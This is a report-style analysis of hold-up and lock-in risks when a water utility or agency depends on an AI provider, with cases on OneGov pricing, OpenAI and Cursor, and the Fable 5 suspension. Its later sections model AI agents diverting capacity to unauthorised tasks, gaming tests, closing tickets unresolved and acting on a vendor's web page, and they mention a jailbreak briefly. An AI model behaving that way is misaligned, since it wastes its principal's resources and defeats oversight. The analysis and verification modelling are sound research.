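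Four of the five contract regimes came from an experiment with human participants that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011. Yao and colleagues added the fifth, which includes a reference price, to see whether merely mentioning a price would change anything.

| Regime | After the seller decides whether to adapt | Human pairs with investment | AI pairs with investment |
|---|---|---|---|
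| No contract | The buyer offers a price, which the seller accepts or rejects | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but both sides know that $15,000 is a common, non-binding price | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer may buy at $15,000; otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer its own price instead | 67.2% | 0% |

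Each prediction comes from working backwards from the last move. Under the plain option, the buyer will pay $15,000 only for a unit worth more than that, so the seller spends $8,000 adapting it and earns $7,000. Under the renegotiable option, the buyer can let the option lapse and offer $1,000. A seller that has already adapted the unit will accept, because losing $7,000 is better than losing $8,000. A seller that foresees this doesn't adapt. Under a fixed price, the seller gets $15,000 either way and has no reason to adapt, so the buyer, expecting a unit worth $10,000, refuses to sign.

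The players were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each instructed to maximise its company's profit. They played 96 business scenarios under all five regimes in three pairings of models, for a total of 1,440 games. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the plain option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. Buyers refused to sign in all 288 fixed-price games. One Claude seller facing a renegotiable option wrote, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

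People had behaved differently. Under the renegotiable option, the seller invested in 43 of 64 human pairs, although the buyer was free to ignore the agreed price. Hoppe and Schmitz thought the written price had become a benchmark for what each side felt entitled to. The AI agents showed no sign of treating the price this way.

No seller adapted the unit under the renegotiable option, so those games could not show how buyers would have treated a seller who did. Yao and colleagues therefore questioned buyers separately and told some of them that the seller had already adapted the unit. These buyers justified the sellers' distrust by offering at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. They offered no more when the researchers tripled all the figures and the unit was worth $66,000.

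A further test comes closest to the water utility's position, because the buyer invests and the seller may set the price. In one scenario, a film studio can build docks that fit only one supplier's motion-capture equipment. Building to the best level costs $30,000 and raises the value of the agreement from $80,000 to $167,500. The models built nothing when a pricing program made the final offer and demanded all but $500 of the value, but they built to the best level and paid $500 when they made the final offer themselves. Opus and Sol chose correctly in all 768 such decisions.

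Two smaller models did much worse when they could set the price. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of $88,900 out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far more than the seller's minimum price. β in the formula can therefore depend on how well a party negotiates as well as on the rules.

The models may have recognised the game, since hold-up is a textbook problem and the original numbers lead to the textbook answer. Yao and colleagues checked this by changing the numbers so that a seller following a simple rule, such as adapting whenever the option price covers the cost, would make the wrong choice. No seller followed that rule in the 48 games that tested it. They tested a second simple rule in only nine games, all with Claude as the seller. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change any investment rate, but the models were still acting for an assigned company in a game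 that spelled out every payoff.

Each game was also played only once, between parties that would never meet again, whereas a real provider has to consider its other customers and its next renewal. The human figures come from a separate experiment with different procedures, so the gap between 67.2% and zero does not precisely measure how people and models differ. Still, a utility that has relied on its provider's negotiators to feel bound by an old price shouldn't assume that an AI negotiator will treat that price as binding.

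### Cheap entry and dear renewal

The later surcharge costs the utility money, but bidders who can foresee it should be willing to pay for the chance to charge it. *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of switching costs, discusses this result under the heading "Bargains Followed by Ripoffs".

In the simplest model, several firms with the same costs compete for a customer in the first of two periods, and the customer would have to pay *S* to switch firms in the second. The firms cannot commit to a second-period price. Once the customer is locked in, the supplier can charge up to its cost plus *S*, because switching to a rival that charges only its cost would save the customer nothing. Each firm knows this at the start, so it is willing to lose up to *S* in the first period to win the customer, and competition pushes the first-period price down to cost minus *S*. Over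 the two periods, the customer pays only the cost of the service.

Suppose the invented utility had signed a four-year contract before the six years that now remain, and that the provider could take the full 24 million at renewal. Serving the utility for the first four years costs 40 million, but competition among the ten bidders would lower the winning bid to 16 million, or 4 million a year. The fee would then rise to 14 million a year, and the utility would pay 84 million over the next six years. Its total bill would be 100 million, the cost of ten years of service. If the utility and provider split the 24 million evenly, the fee would be 7 million a year at first and 12 million later, and the total would be the same.

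The early discount is a serious objection to worrying about hold-up. A utility that complains about paying 14 million may have forgotten that it once paid 4 million. According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, competition for the market "can adequately replace" ordinary competition and can even be fiercer. Even a naive utility gets the early discount if sellers foresee the renewal and compete hard enough.

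However, the discount depends on the bidding. If only two firms bid and one is clearly better, the better firm only has to discount enough to beat the other. Bidders also can't discount for gains they don't foresee. If a regulator unexpectedly demands hourly readings of a contaminant, the provider gains bargaining power that no firm accounted for in its bid. The utility in the running example has paid the full cost of 10 million a year, so it has received no discount to offset a surcharge.

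An opening price can also fall only so far. If the first contract lasted only a year, serving it would cost the provider 10 million, and a bidder expecting to gain 24 million later would have to pay the utility 14 million to pass on that whole gain in advance. The bidder might offer free installation or training instead, but few firms pay their customers cash. A cloud company or government that gains power over the service later may never have bid for the utility's business, and so would have given the utility nothing in advance.

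Even a full refund would not prevent underinvestment, because the discount comes before the utility decides whether to spend 9 million on valve controls. The utility will still expect to lose half of the 15 million in savings, which would leave it with less than the controls cost, so it will still turn them down.

A low initial price followed by a high renewal price can also waste money. A customer that pays almost nothing per use at first will use the service for jobs worth less than they cost the provider, and after renewal it will drop jobs worth more than they cost. The people who benefit from the discount may also differ from those who pay the later price. A manager can take credit for a cheap first contract and retire before the renewal, and next decade's water customers may not have lived in the district during the cheap years.

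Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably make their products incompatible too often. Recent work on AI vendors also treats competition for the first contract as incomplete protection for the customer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites the "invest then harvest" pricing pattern and presents a model in which a locked-in customer also has less reason to monitor its supplier, because it can do less about what it finds.

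### The one-dollar agreements

AI companies are offering the US federal government low entry prices. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, and its programme of government-wide deals is called OneGov. In August 2025, GSA announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The previous government price was $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Six days later, GSA announced Anthropic's Claude for "just $1", though later accounts differ on whether that was per agency or per user. Google soon offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency.

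Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". GAO dismissed his protests for lack of jurisdiction and never ruled on that argument, according to the procurement lawyer Michael Garland, writing for Federal News Network in 2026. Garland compares the deals with a contract under which the Department of Veterans Affairs pays Microsoft $930 million a year. That figure illustrates what he fears, but it followed decades of dependence on a different kind of product, so it isn't a basis for predicting the price of a chatbot.

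A closer precedent is Microsoft's offer of free security upgrades to the government after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. The upgrades were free for no more than a year, according to *Does the US Government Have a Cybersecurity Monoculture Problem?* (Pallardy, 2024). A ProPublica investigation found that Microsoft had calculated that the offer would bring in billions of dollars and shut out competitors. Under the heading "There's no such thing as a free lunch", *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the offer with the AI agreements.

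The first renewals came in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's new terms run from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. They waive a standard licence fee of $15 per user per month and halve the price of usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). On 27 October, Anthropic agreed to a 40% discount on usage, and GSA gave no end date, as MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports. Neither company requires a minimum purchase. Google has kept its 47-cent offer and extended it twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

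These renewals don't look like hold-up, although going from $1 a year to half the commercial rate is a steep rise for a heavy user. A company exploiting its existing customers would charge them more than it charges new ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic are offering the same discounts to state and local governments, which the original agreements did not cover. Even a return to $191 per user would only restore the old price.

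A bigger bill may also reflect greater use, so the total alone is weak evidence of hold-up. Claude usage in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026). The Tribune's *McKinsey flags looming AI spending surge for US agencies* cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that the price of running a fixed level of AI capability has fallen about tenfold a year. Both figures probably don't apply to the same agency, because agencies tend to move to newer and more capable models, but if they did, its bill would double while the price of each task fell by 90%.

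Agencies may not be very locked in yet. In November, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, predicted a significant slowdown in federal AI use as the introductory prices expired, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. An agency that can respond to a higher price by using less AI is in a much better position than a utility that has to keep its pumps running. The original deals also generally left out the programming interfaces that connect a model to other software. Chaillan objected because agencies need those interfaces to switch easily between providers, but leaving them out also made it harder for agencies to build their systems around one model.

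The new Claude agreement covers the programming interface, so agencies can now build Claude into their own systems at prices that may later change a lot. A discount of 40% or 50% also limits what they pay only if the list price doesn't rise. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, says that prices will "eventually increase". The end of 2028 will be a better test of whether renewals become expensive than the autumn of 2026 was. If OpenAI then charges an agency that has rebuilt its records system around ChatGPT more than it charges a comparable new customer, the case that this is hold-up will be much stronger.

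### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up, between General Motors and Fisher Body, may not have been hold-up. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%, and bought 60% of Fisher's shares. Demand for closed cars then grew far faster than expected, and in 1926 General Motors bought the rest of the company.

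Benjamin Klein argued that Fisher used the contract to hold up General Motors. On his account, Fisher employed more labour than it needed and refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, because it earned a 17.6% markup on its costs, including wages and transport. Fisher earned $17.60 on a body that cost $100 to make and deliver, and $21.12 if waste raised the cost to $120. General Motors had committed to one supplier for ten years, so it ended the hold-up by buying Fisher.

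Ronald Coase reexamined the historical evidence in 2000 and found no sign that this had happened. Fisher had built plants close to General Motors' own, and General Motors already held a majority of Fisher's shares. Coase thought General Motors had wanted to bring the Fisher brothers, who ran Fisher, more fully into its management. In the same year, Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argued that the merger had served to coordinate the production of bodies and cars. Robert Freeland went further, arguing that the merger had made General Motors more vulnerable to hold-up because it now depended on the brothers as managers. Klein continued to defend a hold-up explanation.

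Coase's evidence on where the plants were damages Klein's original account, because Klein claimed that refusing to build nearby was one of the two ways Fisher inflated its costs. The evidence doesn't rule out some other form of pressure, and a majority shareholding doesn't guarantee smooth cooperation. But the basic sequence of a long contract, a surge in demand and a buyout fits all these accounts, so we can't use it to choose between them.

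Similarly, a rise in the water utility's fee from 10 million to 12 million would be consistent with either an evenly split hold-up or a genuine increase in the provider's costs.

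## Withheld and degraded service

So far in this report, the provider has bargained over the fee while the pumps kept running, or at worst has given six months' notice. The provider could also switch the AI operator off without notice, slow it down, or do only what the contract literally requires. It would want the utility to notice this pressure, whereas it would conceal a diversion of money or data.

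### What a sudden stop adds

Suppose the utility's staff need 20 days to get the plant running by hand, and each day costs 0.5 million in water tankers, overtime and compensation to customers. A sudden stop then costs the utility 10 million on top of the 24 million for a replacement. The highest surcharge it would pay rises from 4 million a year to 34/6, or about 5.7 million. If the two sides split the gain from agreement evenly, the surcharge rises from 2 million to about 2.8 million.

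These figures are based on manual operation costing no more than the old fee once staff have it running. If it costs 3 million a month more, as in the earlier example of a nine-month gap, the utility would pay the extra for the rest of the fifteen months a replacement takes. This adds about 43 million and raises the ceiling to almost 13 million a year.

In the simpler case, the provider's bargaining power falls as the stoppage continues. By the tenth day the stoppage has cost the utility 5 million that it cannot recover by giving in, and only 5 million of the cost remains to be avoided. The most the utility would pay to end the dispute has fallen to 29/6, or about 4.8 million a year, and by the twentieth day it is back to 4 million. The provider therefore has the most bargaining power just before it stops the service. A standby system that could take over immediately would remove the extra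 10 million.

### When to believe the threat

The utility's loss determines how much it would pay to avoid a stoppage. Whether it should believe the threat depends on what the provider would do after a refusal, and so on what stopping would cost the provider:

*K* = *F* − *C* + *P* + *R*

Here *F* is the fees the provider would lose, *C* the running costs it would save, *P* the penalties it would owe and *R* the profit it would lose on business elsewhere. The threat is credible if the provider expects to gain more than *K* by carrying it out.

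In the invented example, the fees only cover the running costs, so *F* − *C* is zero. If the penalty is 3 million and the lost business is worth 5 million, stopping costs the provider 8 million. If the utility would simply leave, the provider would get nothing in return and would do better to back down. A utility that knows this can ignore the threat of a sudden stop, although it still has to bargain over the 24 million.

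The provider might expect the utility to give in once the taps run dry. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the utility will agree within two days to pay an extra 5 million a year for six years, stopping service brings in 15 million on average and costs 8 million. The utility could rationally accept that demand, since after two days the most it would pay is still 5.5 million a year.

If five other utilities that are just as locked in see what happened and each agree to pay an extra 0.5 million a year, the provider collects an extra 15 million over six years. A reputation for ruthlessness also drives new customers away, but this matters less to a provider with many captive customers and few new ones to win.

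Each successful demand makes the next threat harder to believe. Once the utility pays a surcharge of 2 million a year, the provider would lose 12 million in profit over six years if it stopped, so *K* rises from 8 million to 20 million. A threat becomes easier to believe if the provider's costs rise to 12 million a year while the fee stays at 10 million. Stopping would then save the provider 12 million over those six years, which is more than it would lose from the penalty and the lost business. That provider would rather leave than continue at the old fee, and its demand for more money may be fair.

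Penalties deter a provider only if it expects a court to impose them in time. The newspaper in Klein and colleagues' example had this problem with the press owner.

### Slowing down and working to rule

The provider can put pressure on the utility without breaching the contract by slowing its service. If the contract promises 99% uptime, the AI operator can be down for 3.65 days a year. If each day of downtime costs 0.5 million, the provider could impose costs of about 1.8 million a year and still meet its target.

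Trade unions call a similar tactic working to rule. For example, the provider's engineers may have always answered alarms within ten minutes, although the contract allows four hours. After a quarrel about the fee, they start taking the full four hours. The utility has come to rely on a faster response than the contract requires, much as Hart's power plant relied on low-ash coal.

A provider's staff might also withhold or degrade service out of resentment, without trying to get more money. Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in 2008 that people who feel they got less than a contract entitled them to will cut back on the parts of the job that no court can enforce, which they called "shading". Paying the company a surcharge would not end shading by resentful staff.

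### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is an AI coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November.

The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, and would not supply new models during that period. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought that company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI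 will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the violation was distillation, or training one model on another's output.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", but said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Programmers could keep using the models with their own access keys or through a cloud company, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic, meanwhile, was promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

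OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on how customers may use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

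The evidence that OpenAI held up Cursor is weak, although the sequence of a threat, a missed deadline and then better terms for the side that made the threat looks a lot like hold-up. OpenAI's August notice announced a withdrawal and set no conditions for staying. Cursor's new owner had a record of breaking OpenAI's terms, which gave OpenAI a reason to reconsider that was unrelated to how much Cursor had invested in its models. Cursor also depended little on OpenAI, since 5% of traffic was at stake and other routes were open.

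Another possible explanation is commercial rivalry. The market-research firm IDC (2026) read the notice as turning model access into "a competitive instrument", since it would remove a leading rival to OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. That would be an attempt to weaken a competitor rather than to extract better terms from a customer. But this explanation fits the December agreement badly, because OpenAI ended up supplying the rival with more than before. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. It relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it data-centre capacity, but nothing confirms either.

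On the public evidence, this was a withdrawal over distrust, and perhaps rivalry, that ended in a renegotiation. The case for hold-up would be stronger if the undisclosed terms included a higher price than comparable customers pay. The law would have given Cursor little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider drops them.

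### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models within hours because of a government order. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, a sister version with some safeguards lifted, went to a more limited group. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to be sure of complying was to turn the models off for everybody.

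The Commerce Department issued the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes it as an "is informed" letter under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. The department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter also invoked a section on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

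The order's legal basis is open to dispute because it's unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into a model and gets an answer. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, relying on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as if the technology had left the country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says it is still debated whether existing law clearly supports applying this idea to model access. No other agency reviewed the order beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order needed no such review.

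Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN had learned Amazon found it. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government published no evidence at the time to settle the matter.

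The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had pledged to deter and address security risks and agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

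Anthropic was not holding up its customers. It asked them for nothing, lost revenue and turned the models off for everyone. Whether the government held up Anthropic is harder to say. The government was an outsider that controlled access to the models, and it cut off that access and restored it after receiving promises, some of which went beyond the jailbreak that had prompted the order. Regulators often settle safety concerns this way, and no evidence has emerged that Commerce invented the concern to gain leverage. Suspicion is understandable because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, but neither the lawsuit nor the supply-chain designation appears in the reported terms.

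The motive did not change what the outage cost a customer that had built its operations on Fable 5. The models were unavailable for nearly 19 days, almost as long as the hypothetical utility needs to restore manual operation. At 0.5 million a day, the outage would have cost the utility about 9 million.

Most real customers had an easier alternative, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models, and to check whether their own validation procedures or sector rules required a review before they switched. A water utility would very likely have needed such a review.

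### Newag's trains

The third case involves ordinary control software, not AI. SPS, an independent Polish workshop, had won a contract to overhaul trains that Newag had built for a regional railway, Koleje Dolnośląskie. In 2022 the trains would not move after the overhaul, although SPS could find nothing wrong with them. SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector to examine the software.

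In December 2023, the researchers reported that the software on some trains contained the GPS coordinates of independent workshops and disabled a train that had spent days at one of them. Other conditions, such as a set date, could produce a false fault report. The researchers also found that an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab would unlock a disabled train.

Newag denied ever putting such locks in its software. It suggested that somebody else had tampered with the trains, called the accusations a smear on behalf of a competitor, and sued SPS and the researchers. Polish prosecutors and the country's competition authority opened inquiries. At the end of 2024 the litigation was continuing, and no court had ruled on who was responsible for the code.

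If the researchers are right about what the code did and Newag put it there, this is the clearest hold-up of the three cases. The railway had already bought the trains and could not use them elsewhere or replace them quickly. Locks that disabled trains after rivals repaired them would have pushed the railway towards paying Newag for maintenance, on terms it had not accepted when it bought the trains. If Newag is right, the railway was a victim of sabotage, and in a sense Newag was too. The list of workshop coordinates is hard to explain as an accident, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

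Someone who stops a service to get paid normally has to tell the victim what would restore it, and that message is evidence. Under the alleged method, the manufacturer would not have needed to send such a message, because a railway whose train breaks down after a rival's overhaul will naturally take it back to the company that built it.

### Telling pressure from failure

Suppose the pressure drops in one of the utility's districts and the AI operator doesn't start a second pump. From the control room, staff can't tell whether the provider's data centre is down, a safety rule blocked the command because it resembled a dangerous one, or the provider is slowing the service while the two sides argue about the fee.

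Safety rules can also produce a worse answer instead of a refusal. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic routes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. A water utility has good reasons to ask about bacteria and weaknesses in its control network, so it could get a less capable model for the questions that matter most to it. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

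Routine maintenance can have a similar effect. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google automatically sends requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December 2026. The customer's code keeps working, but the answers, response time and cost change, so an engineer who missed the announcement might well suspect deliberate tampering.

| What to check | Outage | Safety refusal | Deliberate slowdown |
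|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers | Those on the same servers have the same trouble | Anyone who sends the same request has it | Often only the customer in dispute has it |
| Requests affected | Most kinds | Particular subjects or commands | Whatever puts pressure on the customer |
| When it ends | After a repair | After a change to the request or the rule | After the customer gives way |
| Provider's records | Errors and failed equipment | A rule that blocked the request | A change of settings that no fault explains |

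Comparing responses to the same request under different conditions is more informative than waiting for the trouble to end. The utility could record 200 typical sets of sensor readings and submit them every night, once through its own account and once through an auditor's. If both accounts slow down, the cause is probably an outage, but if only the utility's does, the difference needs an explanation. Models can give different answers to the same question by chance, so a single odd result means little. The evidence about Newag trains is persuasive for the same reason, since the software allegedly stopped a mechanically sound train because of a workshop's location.

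The timing of slow service can wrongly suggest that it is deliberate. Suppose the AI operator is slow by accident on one day in twenty, and is slow on four of the ten days after the utility rejects a higher fee. If each day were independent of the others, the chance of four or more slow days would be about one in a thousand. But one faulty server can cause four slow days in a row, and providers often install new versions around contract renewals. The evidence would be much stronger if the pattern recurred in several disputes and the service recovered each time the utility paid.

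A provider can also exploit a failure it didn't cause. If a server breaks and the engineers repair it for every other customer first, the error logs will show a genuine fault. To detect this, the utility would have to compare its waiting time with other customers', and only the provider is likely to have those records.

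## Quiet rent extraction

Unlike a threat to stop the pumps, padding the repair bills works only until the utility notices.

Suppose the hypothetical water utility lets its AI operator spend 20 million a year, on top of the provider's fee, on electricity, repairs, parts and metered computing power. Computing costs 2 million, and a tenth of that capacity goes to work unrelated to water, so the utility loses 200,000. The AI operator also orders 2,500 pump inspections at 1,000 each, and 250 of them are unnecessary, which wastes another 250,000. It buys parts that should cost 3 million from a favoured supplier that charges 5% more, which adds 150,000. In total, the utility loses 600,000 a year, or 3% of the budget.

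This money can go to different parties. The provider gains from the inspections if its own engineers do them and bill for each visit. According to Klein, Fisher Body gained in a similar way, by inflating costs on which it earned a markup. The supplier gains from selling the parts and may pay the provider a commission. The AI operator uses the diverted computing power for some other task.

Small reductions in quality are harder to detect because they barely show in the budget. If the provider assigns fewer engineers to leak reports, a leak might run for nine days instead of six. The provider saves on wages, and the utility's accounts show at most a slightly higher pumping bill.

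All of this can look innocent. Frequent inspections may be a sensible precaution, and the expensive valve may last longer. An honest mistake can cost the utility just as much, so the size of a loss doesn't show that anyone took advantage.

### Agency rent and monopoly rent

Agency rent is what an agent gains beyond its due because the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. The utility can't see the computing power being diverted, and although it can see every inspection visit, it doesn't know that the pumps were sound. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff's warning that delegation exposes a principal to abuse when the agent has discretion "the exercise of which cannot easily be observed or verified".

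Monopoly rent comes from a lack of alternatives, and the surcharge of up to 4 million a year is such a rent, even though the provider has a monopoly over only one customer. If the utility could see every command and invoice, it would refuse the 250 needless inspections but still have to pay the surcharge. If it could instead switch suppliers instantly and for free, the surcharge would disappear, but the next provider could add needless inspections just as easily.

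Agency rent is also narrower than agency cost. Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided agency costs into three parts in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their division to AI agents. The parts are the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good behaviour, and the loss that remains because the agent still decides differently from how the principal would have. If the utility pays auditors 100,000 and they find nothing wrong, it has an agency cost, but nobody has earned an agency rent.

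*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so it lacks the usual reason to cheat. It may still serve its principal badly. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved, and an agent that reads a vendor's web page may act on claims its principal would have rejected. The AI operator could therefore favour an expensive parts supplier without gaining anything from it. The supplier would get the 150,000, and the utility would be no better off than if the AI operator had a motive. There is disagreement about how large the agency rents of AI systems themselves could grow.

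### What lock-in adds

Lock-in raises monopoly rent directly, because a higher switching cost allows a higher surcharge. It raises agency rent mainly by reducing the benefit of looking for hidden losses.

If the utility could leave at no cost, discovering the loss of 600,000 a year would save it 3.6 million over six years, so it would pay up to that amount for an audit certain to find the loss. But if leaving costs 24 million and the utility has no other remedy, the audit is worth nothing because the utility can't gain from what it finds. Burnat and Davidson's model, in which locked-in customers monitor less, uses the same reasoning. A real utility could usually ask for a refund or go to court, so an audit would be worth something between zero and 3.6 million.

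After a long relationship, the utility also has less to compare its costs against. It hasn't asked rival firms for bids in years, and the engineers who could have judged whether a pump needed an inspection have retired.

Hidden extraction can even let the provider collect more than the ceiling on the surcharge. The utility leaves if it knows that staying costs more than an extra 4 million a year. If the provider openly charges an extra 3.9 million and secretly takes another 0.6 million, it collects 4.5 million a year, and the utility stays because it doesn't know the total.

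A utility that already pays a surcharge of 2 million a year wouldn't leave if it caught the provider cheating it out of another 600,000, because the total of 2.6 million is still below the ceiling. The surcharge is therefore unlikely to make the provider more honest, even though it gives the provider more to lose if the utility leaves.

### How prices can restrain diversion

Competitive markets might limit diversion even without close monitoring, because a firm whose resources are diverted earns less. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines this with a theoretical model of a whole economy.

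Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of AI capacity, *A*. An AI agent devotes part of it, *b*, to an unauthorised task and leaves *a* = *A* − *b* for useful work. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The score enters as ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀), so each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less than the one before. The weight ψ sets how much the score matters to the agent, and *b*₀ sets how quickly the reward for each extra unit shrinks as *b* grows.

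If the agent diverts anything, it stops at the point where one more unit of capacity would bring the same reward in either use:

*m* × *R* = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

Here *R* is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and *m* is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after any economy-wide loss. We assume for now that no such loss can happen, so *m* is 1. In Pinter's main illustration, *A* is 1, ψ is 0.023 and *b*₀ is 0.1. Before the agent diverts any capacity, the unauthorised task is worth 0.23 per unit of capacity to it and useful work is worth 0.20, so it starts to divert. The reward from diversion then falls and the return to useful work rises until they are equal, which happens when the agent is diverting about 1.4% of capacity. If ψ were below 0.02, the agent could still have the wrong objective but would divert nothing.

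Falling wages add to this restraint, though by less than the scarcity of useful work does. When agents across the economy divert more, employees have less useful AI work to combine with their own, so firms want fewer employees. The supply of labour is fixed, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to stop diverting. Pinter calls this price discipline. In the illustration, if every agent diverted half its capacity, the return to useful work would rise by about 59% at the old wage and by about 74% once wages had fallen.

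A single utility can't rely on the wage effect, because one AI operator is too small to change wages. The restraint also works only on an agent whose objective gives some weight to the principal's income. It would not restrain a provider that profits from needless inspections.

### How shared risk weakens the restraint

Pinter then assumes that diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. For example, one agent's unauthorised actions might damage systems that other firms use. The loss reduces profits but not the score, since an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if the firm loses its income later. As a loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less rewarding relative to the unauthorised task, so agents divert more, which raises the risk further.

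With this risk included, the same economy can settle at either of two levels of diversion. At the low level, agents divert about 3% of capacity, the chance of a loss is about 14%, and firms expect to keep 86% of their profit. At the high level, agents divert about 87%, a loss is almost certain, and firms expect to keep about 2%. The two cases differ only in expectations, not in technology or objectives. The return on useful work is high enough to keep agents doing it only if they expect little diversion elsewhere. The equations also have a solution at 35%, but it is unstable, because a small error in expectations grows and moves the economy towards 3% or 87%.

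The high-diversion outcome depends on strong assumptions. In this illustration, the common loss destroys 99% of output. The feedback also disappears if the loss reduces the agent's score in the same proportion as profits, so the outcome depends heavily on whether a real agent's rewards would survive damage to the firms it works for.

Pinter finds that when one provider controls the AI operators of many firms, this can raise or reduce diversion. A provider that takes the whole group into account has one more reason to divert, because diversion lowers the wages its clients pay. It also has a reason to hold back, because a common loss would hurt all of them.

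Firms in the model cannot switch AI agents, so the model doesn't measure how much harm lock-in does. Pinter suggests that letting firms choose among competing providers could add another source of discipline, but a utility facing a switching cost of 24 million would benefit little from that choice.

### Paying for verification

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for useless work. Verification of intensity *s* reduces the weight on the unauthorised task from ψ to ψe^(−*s*). In one numerical example, owners choose an intensity of about 0.81, which cuts the weight by more than half, but the agents still divert about 37% of capacity.

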